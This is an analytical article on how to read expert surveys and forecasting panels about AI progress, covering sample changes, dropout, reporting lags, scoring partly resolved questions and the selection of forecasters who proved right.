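If the organisers know who belongs to which group, they can easily tell that the overall median shifted because the mix of participants changed. The early group's median is 2035 in both surveys, and the others' is 2050 in both. Reweighting the second survey to match the first one's mix of groups also brings the overall median back to 2050. Neither check works if the organisers never recorded the trait that separates the groups.

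A change of participants can also hide a change of opinion. If the early group shrank from 50% to 30% while everyone moved their date five years earlier, the median would stay at 2045.

For averages there is a simple rule:

change in the average = change in the group's share × gap between the groups' averages

In the example, the groups' averages are 2039 and 2053, so the overall average moves by 0.2 × 14 = 2.8 years. The rule is only approximate for medians, as the example shows, but it can help estimate roughly how different the newcomers' forecasts would have to be to explain a shift.

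### AI Impacts' four surveys

| Fieldwork | Venues | Year in which HLMI reaches a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 2061 |
| June to August 2022 | 2 | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 2042 |

The first three dates come from Grace and colleagues and the last from Portfolio, which gives 2059 for the 2022 survey. The difference is presumably due to rounding, since AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a wait of 37 years.

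AI Impacts says almost all of the questions stayed the same from round to round, so new wording is unlikely to have caused the shift. But the people surveyed did change, and the largest move, 13 years, came in the round when AI Impacts went from two venues to six.

Grace and colleagues compared respondents from the original venues with those from the new ones and found that their dates for HLMI differed by only a quarter of a year. About 42% of the people who opened the survey had published at neither original venue, so by the rule above, adding the new venues moved the date by about 0.42 × 0.25 = 0.1 years. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the difference was 6.3 years, which could account for 2.6 years of a 48-year shift.

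Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Among people who named a number of years, the average predicted wait for HLMI, excluding the most extreme answers, was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022 (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4 years). But a significance test can't distinguish a change of opinion from a change of participants, because both produce a real difference between the samples.

The venue check also can't show whether the mix of researchers publishing at the original venues had changed. Where someone studied is one trait clearly linked to earlier dates. In 2023, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and they made up about 39% of those whose region was known. Even if their share had risen from zero to 100%, the date would have moved by only 11 of the 13 years. To explain the five-year move between 2023 and 2024,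 their share would have had to rise by 45 percentage points, to 84%.

An influx of young researchers doesn't seem to explain the change, because time in the field had no significant effect on the forecast dates. But that comparison used groups of only 36 to 65 people, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

The fourth survey may have been the first to remove people invited by mistake, who were 23% of its respondents. The 2023 exclusions that Grace and colleagues list are for invalid or incomplete answers. If the same share of the 2023 sample didn't belong there, their dates would have had to be about 22 years later than everyone else's for their removal to produce the whole five-year move (5 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 22).

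So a real change of opinion among published researchers is a much more likely explanation for the 13-year move, which came in the survey after ChatGPT's release. An unrecorded trait, such as enthusiasm for the subject, could have contributed. But if the share of enthusiasts had grown by 20 percentage points, as in the example, their forecasts would have to be 65 years earlier than the others' to explain the whole move. The cause of the five-year move is less certain, because a few small changes in the sample could together explain much of it, and the response rate fell from 15% to 10% between those two rounds.

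Some researchers presumably answered more than one round. If AI Impacts can identify them, it could separately compare their answers across rounds, which would make part of the series a panel.

### When the answers are older than the report

The results of the fourth survey came out in September 2026, 21 months after the fieldwork. Fieldwork for the previous round ended on 24 October 2023, and Grace and colleagues released a preprint less than three months later, on 5 January 2024.

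The newest publication in autumn 2025 was the journal version of the 2023 results, which appeared in October and gave a date of 2047. Researchers had given the organisers a date of 2042 ten months earlier, but on 31 October 2025 AI Impacts was still describing the 2024 results as coming soon.

A lag matters more when opinion is changing fast. Between the third and fourth surveys, the date moved five years earlier in 14 months. At that pace it would have reached 2034 or 2035 by September 2026, but at the 2016 to 2022 pace of one year every six years, it would still have been about 2042. Two surveys are too few to establish a trend, so neither figure is a forecast of what a new survey would find.

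Some of the respondents may have answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model. 80,000 Hours' *What happened with AI in 2024?* dates the announcement to late December and describes the model as a large leap. LEAP's Wave 8 answers are about 16 months newer than AI Impacts' latest. Anyone putting forecasts in chronological order should therefore use the fieldwork dates.

### Asking the same people again

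LEAP asked its panelists in summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. The question used the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is for technologies of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

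Panelists divided their probability among the levels. Someone who gives 30% to level 7, 50% to level 8 and 20% to level 9 has an expected level of 0.3 × 7 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.9. For the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, and for the public, the Forecasting Research Institute reports these averages:

| Group | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
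| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is what you get if everyone moves 20 percentage points of probability up by one level.

The institute compares matched respondents (people who answered both waves) to guard against dropout bias, which arises when the people who leave a panel think differently from those who stay. Suppose a panel has 100 members, half with an expected level of 8.5 and half with 7.5, for an average of 8. By the later wave, 10 of the first half and 30 of the second have left, perhaps because people who expect little from AI lose interest in monthly surveys about it. The 60 who remain average (40 × 8.5 + 20 × 7.5) ÷ 60 = 8.17. The panel's average has risen by 0.17, almost as much as that of LEAP's experts, although nobody has changed an answer. A matched comparison uses only those 60 people's answers, which average 8.17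 in both waves, so it correctly shows no change.

Matching can't show the current views of the people who left. If a third of the Wave 1 experts had left and none of them had changed their views, the rise across all the original experts would be 0.13 instead of 0.20. Studies of this kind can lose many participants, as the XPT did when about half of its experts dropped out.

Individual answers moved much more than the averages. Of the participants, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one. Some of this may be noise, since people who can't remember their old answer may divide their probability differently even if their beliefs haven't changed. Surveying a new sample each time would show only the small net movement.

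The net movement is probably still too large to be noise. If individual changes follow a bell curve and about a quarter of them exceed one level, their standard deviation is about 0.9. If 210 of the 264 people were experts and 54 were superforecasters, the standard errors of the average changes are 0.9 ÷ √210 = 0.06 and 0.9 ÷ √54 = 0.12, so both groups' averages rose by more than three standard errors.

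Taking part in a panel may change people's opinions. Panelists answer questions about AI every month, which could lead them to read more about it or take it more seriously. The public panelists provide a partial check, because their average hardly moved. If repeated questioning raised everyone's answers equally, it could explain at most 0.07 of the experts' 0.20 increase. But experts may react differently, so a better check would be to ask newly recruited experts the same question and compare their answers with those of existing members.

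The choice of statistic affects how large the change looks. Among matched experts, the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. A forecaster can join that group by moving a single percentage point. For example, going from 41% on level 7 and 40% on level 8 to 40% and 41% raises her expected level by only 0.01.

People who quit partway through a questionnaire can also affect comparisons between repeated surveys. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of AI Impacts' respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes fell from 48% to 38%. But only 559 of the 738 respondents answered that question in 2022, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If all 179 people who didn't answer in 2022 would have given less than 10%, that year's share would have been 0.48 × 559 ÷ 738 = 36%, and there would have been no fall. That is the worst case,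 but the higher completion rate in 2023 could still explain much of the apparent change.

### Platforms that anyone can join or leave

Open platforms have no publication lag, but their participants can change every day. Grace and colleagues report that the Metaculus estimate for the first general AI system was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in January 2025, a shift of eight years earlier in about two years. 80,000 Hours also gives 2031 in its review of 2024.

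Forecasters who revised their dates and newcomers who entered earlier ones could both have moved the Metaculus estimate earlier. Exciting AI news may attract people who already expect rapid progress. Abandoned forecasts can have the opposite effect, because an old forecast of 2045 can keep the estimate later for as long as the platform counts it. Metaculus could separate these influences by publishing the change among people who forecast both before and after a given date.

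Surveys with an open invitation have the same problem. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites readers to forecast the coming year and answer whichever questions they like. It reports that forecasters in its previous round had a median of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence, defined as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. The 12-year gap between this and AI Impacts' 2042, from surveys a year or so apart, may not reflect a change of opinion, because these forecasters chose to take part and their milestone covers only cognitive tasks. Comparing two rounds of the same open survey would also be risky, since different people may answer each question each time.

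### What to ask when experts "shorten their timelines"

The forecast time until HLMI can shrink because years have passed, because the expected date has moved earlier, or both. Portfolio reports that this time fell from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024. Of that 27-year drop, 8 years came from the passage of time and 19 from an earlier expected date.

Identifying a change of opinion requires an earlier answer to the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's Wave 8 summary is titled *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, but its matched comparison is about the size of AI's impact by 2040. It gives no earlier AGI date from the panel, so the median of 2050 can't show whether the panelists now expect AGI sooner.

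It also helps to know which part of the forecast moved. AI Impacts' respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025 when asked in 2016, by 2029 when asked in 2022 and by 2027 when asked in 2023. Between 2016 and 2023, the 50% date moved 14 years earlier, while the 10% date moved two years later. Researchers surveyed after 2016 also gave later dates for 15 of 18 narrower, nearer-term tasks from the 2016 survey, such as folding laundry.

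Readers need to know who answered each survey and when. If the same people were surveyed again, readers can check how the answers changed among those who responded both times, and how many people dropped out. If each survey drew a new sample, they can look for results by subgroup and work out how different the newcomers would have to be to explain the shift. A report that gives only two medians establishes only that the later group named an earlier date.

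## Scoring forecasts when only some questions have resolved

Comparing a panel's old and new answers shows whether its members changed their minds, but only comparing their forecasts with what happened can show whether they were right to. Few AI forecasts have come due so far, and those that have are not always a fair sample of the rest.

### The XPT's first 38 outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, had resolved. They covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The institute compares accuracy in standard deviations. The last column of the table converts the gaps into ranks, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

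| Comparison | Gap in standard deviations | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate XPT group and least accurate XPT group | 0.18 | 57th percentile against the 50th |
| Median of the participants' forecasts and a typical participant | About 1 | 84th percentile against the 50th |
| Typical XPT participant and educated members of the public | 1.82 | 50th percentile against the 3rd |

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate, and the small difference was not statistically significant. Both were far more accurate than the public. The median forecast was more accurate than most of the individual forecasters who contributed to it, as one would expect if some of their errors cancelled out.

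However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast did not beat the trend rule either, and there is only weak evidence that it was slightly better than the no-change rule. FRI explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

Questions about unlikely events can make a simple rule look better than it is. Suppose ten independent events each have a 2% chance of happening. A forecaster who gives each one 2% is right about the risk, unlike a rule that gives each one 0%. But there is an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that none of the events happens, in which case the rule gets the better score. It takes many more than ten such questions to show the forecaster's advantage.

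The overall result also hides large errors in opposite directions. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the results that AI systems achieved on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

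| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. So the experts' lead on AI doesn't show that they were better forecasters in general. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, and this made them more accurate only on AI.

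### How surprising the AI results were

Even a perfect forecaster would not have averaged 100% for things that happened, so 100% is the wrong benchmark for the average of 24.6%. On a question about a score or a year, the percentage presumably means the chance of progress at least as fast as what occurred. Progress should be faster than a good forecaster's median half the time, so her percentages should average 50% over many questions.

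With only four questions, the average can be well below 50% by bad luck. If the four outcomes are independent, the chance that a well-calibrated forecaster gets an average of a or less is (4a)⁴ ÷ 24, for values of a up to 25%. That gives

superforecasters: (4 × 0.097)⁴ ÷ 24 = 0.1%

experts: (4 × 0.246)⁴ ÷ 24 = 3.9%

But the outcomes were not independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. If the outcomes had been perfectly correlated, they would count as a single result, and the chances would be about 10% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. The true chances lie between these figures and the ones that assume independence. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation for the superforecasters' numbers and a somewhat better one for the experts'.

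### Why early results favour people who expected change

A question such as "Will this happen within five years?" can resolve "yes" at any time, but it can't resolve "no" until the five years are over. Anyone who scores the resolved questions before then sees only the events that happened.

If 100 such questions each have a true chance of 50%, and the events are spread evenly over the five years, about 20 questions will have resolved after two years, all "yes". A forecaster who always says 90% then has a Brier score of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, while one who always says 50%, the correct probability, has 0.25. At the end of the five years, 50 questions have resolved "yes" and 50 "no". The first forecaster's score is now 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41, and the second's is still 0.25.

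The scorer could wait for the deadline. If she can't, she can convert each five-year forecast into the probability it implied for the first two years. If events are spread evenly over the five years, a 50% forecast implies a 20% chance within two years, and a 90% forecast implies 36%. She can then score these probabilities on all 100 questions, counting the 80 open ones as "not yet".

| Method | Always 90% | Always 50% |
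|---|---|---|
| After two years, resolved questions only | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| After two years, all questions, with two-year probabilities | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| After five years, all questions | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Including the open questions in the score puts the better forecaster ahead again. This works only if forecasters have said how their probability is spread over time, which is a good reason for surveys to ask about several years or percentages rather than one.

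The bias favours people who expect change, which in AI forecasting usually means people who predict early dates. If a milestone arrives in 2026, everyone who predicted a later year looks too slow, but if it hasn't arrived by then, a forecast of 2040 can't earn any credit yet.

Questions that resolve on a fixed date avoid this problem, because they come due whether progress has been fast or slow. The XPT's AI questions included some of these and some that resolve only when an event happens. For the Olympiad, participants forecast the year in which AI would win gold, so that question could resolve by mid-2025 only because AI had already won it. For the three benchmark questions, they forecast how high a score would be, almost certainly on a set date. Other questions had explicit dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes one about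 spending on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

Leaving out the Olympiad raises the average probability to 12.2% for superforecasters and 30% for experts. By the calculation above, with three independent outcomes, the chance of doing this badly by luck is 0.8% for superforecasters and 12% for experts. So early resolution makes the groups look somewhat worse than they were, but it can't explain the low probabilities superforecasters gave on the benchmarks.

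One important open-ended question in the XPT is still unresolved. According to Hadshar and FRI's write-up of the tournament's AI timelines, participants forecast when a single AI system would pass a demanding two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game quickly. The superforecasters' 90% range was 2035 to 2120, and the range for the nine domain experts who answered was 2029 to 2100. If such a system arrives in 2030, the date will fall within the experts' range but outside the superforecasters'. If none has arrived by then, the question will stay open, and a scorer who counts only resolved questions will leave it out.

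A fixed date is not enough if people could keep changing their forecasts until it came. Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) opened in December 2021 and resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. Users could enter forecasts until the day it resolved, so the community median of 95.05% shown on its page probably reflects scores they already knew rather than foresight. XPT participants could not change their forecasts after October 2022.

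### What the missing link with long-run views means

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) concludes that short-term accuracy provides limited evidence about whose long-term risk estimates are most credible, though FRI had hoped it would help readers judge this. On the questions resolved so far, the correlations between accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

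It would go too far to conclude that skilled forecasters have no distinctive view of long-run risk. With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 or larger to be significant at the usual 5% level. Luck also makes real correlations look smaller. Suppose that only a fifth of the differences between people's scores reflect lasting skill, and that the true correlation between skill and a person's risk estimate is −0.3, meaning that better forecasters tend to be less worried. The correlation that FRI could expect to see is then

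−0.3 × √0.2 = −0.13

which is too small to be significant. The assumed fifth is only an illustration, but luck probably matters a lot here, because each participant answered only some of the near-term questions.

The 38 questions also aren't 38 independent tests. A participant who expected language models to improve quickly would have done well on all three benchmarks because of that one opinion. If they expected every technology to improve quickly, they would have lost some of that gain on the climate questions. Scoring the AI questions separately would remove the effect of the climate questions, but the score would rest on very few independent outcomes.

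The short horizon may be an even bigger obstacle. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. People who give similar forecasts for 2024 will get similar scores for 2024, however much they disagree about 2100, so those scores give little reason to favor either side of the long-run dispute.

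Karger and colleagues suspect that people look more freely for evidence that confirms their beliefs when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome. That is possible, but the pattern can also be explained without this bias. If extinction requires AI far more capable than the systems of 2024, a person can be very worried about it and still expect nothing unusual by 2024.

More XPT questions resolve in 2030, and some bear more directly on the dispute about what AI will do to society. They include labour-force participation in rich countries and the share of US economic output from software and information services. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, though Hadshar's table shows only five domain experts answered.

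A "no" on the Bostrom question would hardly favour either group, because it is only 0.99 ÷ 0.91 = 1.09 times as likely on the superforecasters' number as on the experts'. A "yes" would clearly favour the experts, because it is nine times as likely on their number. The question can resolve "yes" before 2030 but not "no", so scoring it before then introduces the bias described above.

### LEAP's first scorable forecasts

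LEAP is also starting to produce results, including one on METR's measure of the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. The panel's median forecasts for the end of 2026 ranged from 3 hours (the public) to 3.5 hours (superforecasters). On 8 May, METR listed a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already above the public's forecast and only 24 minutes below the superforecasters', with more than seven months left in the year.

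The forecast is about a record, which can't fall, so new results before the end of the year can show that a forecast was too low but not that it was too high. This is the same early-resolution bias, but in a question with a fixed date. These forecasts do look likely to be too low, because they would be right only if progress nearly stopped after May. If the record doubled every seven months from then on, the pace implied by the experts' own forecast, it would reach about 6.7 hours by the end of December.

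A fair score also needs the date of each answer. The survey stayed open until 11 May, so anyone who answered in the last few days could have seen METR's result. FRI could separate these answers from the earlier ones.

LEAP's other early result comes from LiveCodeBench Pro, where GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of hard problems. The median expert had forecast 14% for 2026 and had not expected 33% until the end of 2030, about five years after GPT-5.2 reached it. The Forecasting Research Institute takes this as a sign that the median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

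One reason for caution, raised in a reader's comment below FRI's post, is that the set contained only 15 hard problems. Each was worth almost seven percentage points, so 33% means that the model solved five. When FRI asked the question, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 thus added two problems to those that at least one model had solved.

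Because the test gets new problems every quarter, a model has several chances to get a high score by luck. A model that solves 20% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six. Over four quarterly sets, it would do so at least once about half the time. The 33% may therefore overstate the model's ability. But the panelists were forecasting the best score rather than the model's average ability, so they should have allowed for luck, and 14% was still too low.

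A third LEAP forecast, of when AI will beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, is close to resolving. The groups' median dates ranged from 2028 to 2033. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. This doesn't yet settle the question, because finding no significant difference doesn't show that AI is better.

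Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters behind the benchmark's fixed 2024 score worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss and revise, so the models may still be behind the best human teams. This is a reasonable objection to calling the models superforecasters, but a weaker defense of the later dates, because LEAP's question was about beating the same 2024 baseline.

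### Forecasts for the end of 2025

A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, avoids much of the early-resolution problem because its 421 participants made their forecasts about a year ahead, for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares those forecasts with the outcomes. The starting values for the benchmarks include scores from o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024.

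| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
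| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. It was more accurate than a forecast of "no change" on six of the seven questions, all but the one about public concern. The XPT's poor performance against simple rules therefore doesn't mean that assuming no change is a good way to forecast AI.

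The biggest surprise was revenue. The starting figure was partly out of date, and the correct one was about $6.4 billion. But even someone who knew this and expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Participants could also give a range they were 80% sure contained the answer. About 77% of these ranges contained it across the seven questions, but only 58% did for revenue.

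Three yes-or-no questions also resolved, all about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models. The median participant gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, almost the same as the 0.25 for always saying 50%. A fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

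Even results for a fixed date depend on how they are measured. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores aren't quite comparable. Epoch AI first reported a final score of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the median forecast's error from about 6 points to 13.

AI Digest recruited these participants mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. They had also watched several years of rapid progress before they answered. Either the group's different makeup or the progress they had seen could explain why their benchmark forecasts were too low less often than those of the XPT's participants.

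The survey provides another test of whether near-term accuracy is related to long-run views. Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. The difference between the groups is tiny and not statistically significant (p = 0.39). Epoch AI points out that people can expect HLMI late for reasons unrelated to benchmarks. Someone may expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but doubt that high scores bring AI much closer to replacing workers, and accurate benchmark forecasts can't show whether that doubt is justified.

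### Do experts systematically underestimate AI?

The claim is strongest for benchmarks and for forecasts from the early 2020s. Sarma and colleagues describe a contest that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters gave much too little probability to the MATH scores that AI systems reached. The experts' forecasts improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' remained too low. In the XPT, superforecasters' forecasts were also further below the outcomes than experts' were, but this isn't fully independent evidence because the XPT and Steinhardt's contest both include MATH and cover much the same period.

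In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) extends the claim to the 18 months before October 2026. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He says his own March 2025 forecasts were also too slow. By his rule, what company leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months. The upper end is three times as long as promised, so "slightly" understates their optimism.

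AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a tally of 11 prominent predictions, gives the opposite impression. Five had been settled by September 2026, and four of those had failed because they expected too much, including predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The only correct one was the Olympiad gold medal, which the XPT's participants had thought very unlikely.

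This result was almost inevitable because the ledger collects the most prominent claims, and all five of the settled ones predicted that AI would achieve something by a certain time. Such a claim can be wrong only if progress is slower than predicted. A prediction that AI would not reach a milestone could be wrong because progress was faster, but those predictions rarely attract much attention. The ledger is a useful warning about bold announcements, but it provides little evidence about the typical expert.

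Most of the overestimates, however, concern what happens outside the laboratory, such as radiologists' jobs, the work of agents and the public's worries. But revenue is also a measure of adoption, and even forecasters with very short timelines expected only about half of what the companies achieved. The results therefore don't support the conclusion that people underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how quickly it spreads.

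Experts have often underestimated benchmark progress, by a lot in 2021 and 2022 and less consistently since. This is good reason to think a panel's median forecast for next year's benchmark score is more likely too low than too high, particularly if the panel consists of superforecasters. It is a much weaker reason to move the same panel's AGI date earlier, because that date also depends on how benchmark scores translate into useful work, and the resolved questions about that give evidence in both directions.

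## Judging forecasters who turned out to be right

Being right counts in a forecaster's favour, but much less if readers only heard of her because she was right. This matters for AI because so many forecasts of progress were too low that readers may look for the few people who expected more and trust whatever they predict next. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* discusses the same problem in writing about business. One of its examples is a 2018 New York Times article about the morning habits of 300 "high achievers". The article can't show that a habit helps people succeed, because it leaves out everyone who has the habit and achieves little. To judge a bold forecaster, readers need to know about the equally bold people whose forecasts failed.

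### The best score among many

Suppose 1,000 equally skilled people enter a forecasting tournament, so that only luck separates their scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best one will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations better than the mean. A person chosen in advance has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring that well, but at least one of the 1,000 will do so about half the time.

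If skill accounts for some share of the variance in scores, we should expect the same share of the winner's lead to come from skill. In the table, this share is assumed to be 30%.

| Entrants | Winner's expected lead, in standard deviations | Part of the lead due to skill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.2 |

The winner among 1,000 should therefore finish about one standard deviation above average in the next tournament, ahead of roughly 83% of the field. That makes her a good forecaster, but probably not the best. The most skilled of the 1,000 has an expected advantage of 3.24 × √0.3 = 1.8 standard deviations over the average forecaster, and most likely had worse luck than the winner.

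Longer records are better evidence of skill because luck averages out. If skill accounts for 30% of the variance in forecasters' scores over 20 independent questions, it accounts for (4 × 0.3) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.3) = 63% over 80 such questions. Famous AI predictions usually come from people with much shorter scored records, and nobody knows how many other people made competing predictions.

### Why bold forecasts win

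Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening. Of 100 forecasters, 95 say 20% and five say 95%. If it happens, the five have a Brier score of 0.0025 and the other 95 have 0.64, so the five take all the top places. But their expected score beforehand was much worse:

the five: 0.2 × 0.0025 + 0.8 × 0.9025 = 0.72

the other 95: 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16

A reader who doesn't know the true chance should still learn something when the event happens. If she had thought it 10% likely that the five had the right probability and 90% likely that the majority did, her confidence in the five should rise to

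0.1 × 0.95 ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 35%

She should take them more seriously than before and still put more trust in the majority.

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. This is because people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions, according to *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, a summary from NYU Stern, Christina Fang's university.

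In a simplified model of the effect, an outcome follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and anything above 2 counts as extreme. Two forecasters, one careful and one excitable, each see a clue, which is the outcome plus a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. Half of the variance in the clue is noise, so the best forecast is half the clue. The careful forecaster gives that forecast, while the excitable one repeats the clue unchanged.

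| Over 1,000 rounds | Careful | Excitable |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Extreme predictions | 2.3 | 79 |
| Correct extreme predictions | 1.4 | 14 |
| Share of extreme predictions that are correct | 61% | 18% |

If half of all forecasters are excitable, they will make about 91% of the correct extreme predictions, even though their average squared error is twice that of the other forecasters. A magazine that interviewed everyone who predicted the latest upheaval would therefore mostly interview excitable forecasters.

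*Predicting the Next Big Thing* supports its formal model with two laboratory experiments and with professionals' quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the Wall Street Journal. According to Denrell's *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), the experts who stayed closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall. Those with one or two spectacular contrarian successes were wrong more often than not, even though other people regarded them as the real sages.

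A critic on the investment site Daily Speculations objects that the data run only from mid-2002 to mid-2005. The objection is fair, because three years of quarterly forecasts is only about 12 rounds, and a single unusual episode could dominate them. The finding also depends on extreme outcomes being rare. Interest rates seldom move far in three months, so a conventional forecast is hard to beat. But in the early 2020s, AI benchmark scores repeatedly rose faster than most forecasters expected, and someone who disagreed with the majority then may have understood the subject better. Her forecasts on other questions would help to show whether she did or was just exaggerating, because a habitual exaggerator will have exaggerated there too.

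### What a prize for first place rewards

Honest forecasters can also have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose 100 people enter a contest with ten independent questions, and everyone believes that each event has a 70% chance. If all of them say 70%, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of the prize. Now suppose one of them says 100% to every question. She gets the best score if no more than one of the events fails to happen, and the probability of that is

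0.7¹⁰ + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ = 15%

By exaggerating she becomes 15 times as likely to win, even though her expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30.

Lichtendahl and Winkler analyse this incentive in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007). They find that a forecaster who wants to do better than a rival should typically move her stated probabilities towards zero or one. As a result, forecasters whose private beliefs are well calibrated can look overconfident. Someone who knows about the competition can correct for it when using their forecasts.

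Organisers can remove the incentive by making the prize a lottery. With n entrants, each person's chance of winning could be

(1 ÷ n) × (1 + average Brier score of the others − own Brier score)

These chances always add up to 100%. In the example, exaggerating would lower the entrant's chance from 1% to 0.01 × (1 + 0.21 − 0.30) = 0.91%, so she does best by saying what she believes. However, an excellent forecaster is only slightly more likely to win than a mediocre one. Skill matters more if organisers hold a separate lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* describes a simpler option for organisers who can pay everybody, which keeps honesty the best policy by basing each forecaster's payment on how far their result is above or below the average of the others.

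People who publish AI forecasts mostly compete for attention, which works rather like a prize for first place. The AI 2027 website introduces its authors partly by their records, stating that Kokotajlo's earlier AI predictions "have held up well" and that Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. This isn't evidence that either of them exaggerates. Lifland's ranking is the more informative credential because a leaderboard compares many people by a common rule, though readers would need to know how many people and questions it covers.

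### Evidence that skill lasts

Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters kept their advantage in later years. If scores were all luck, the winners of one year would be average the next. So it is reasonable to trust people with good records more than others, provided the record is long and they were chosen before the next test.

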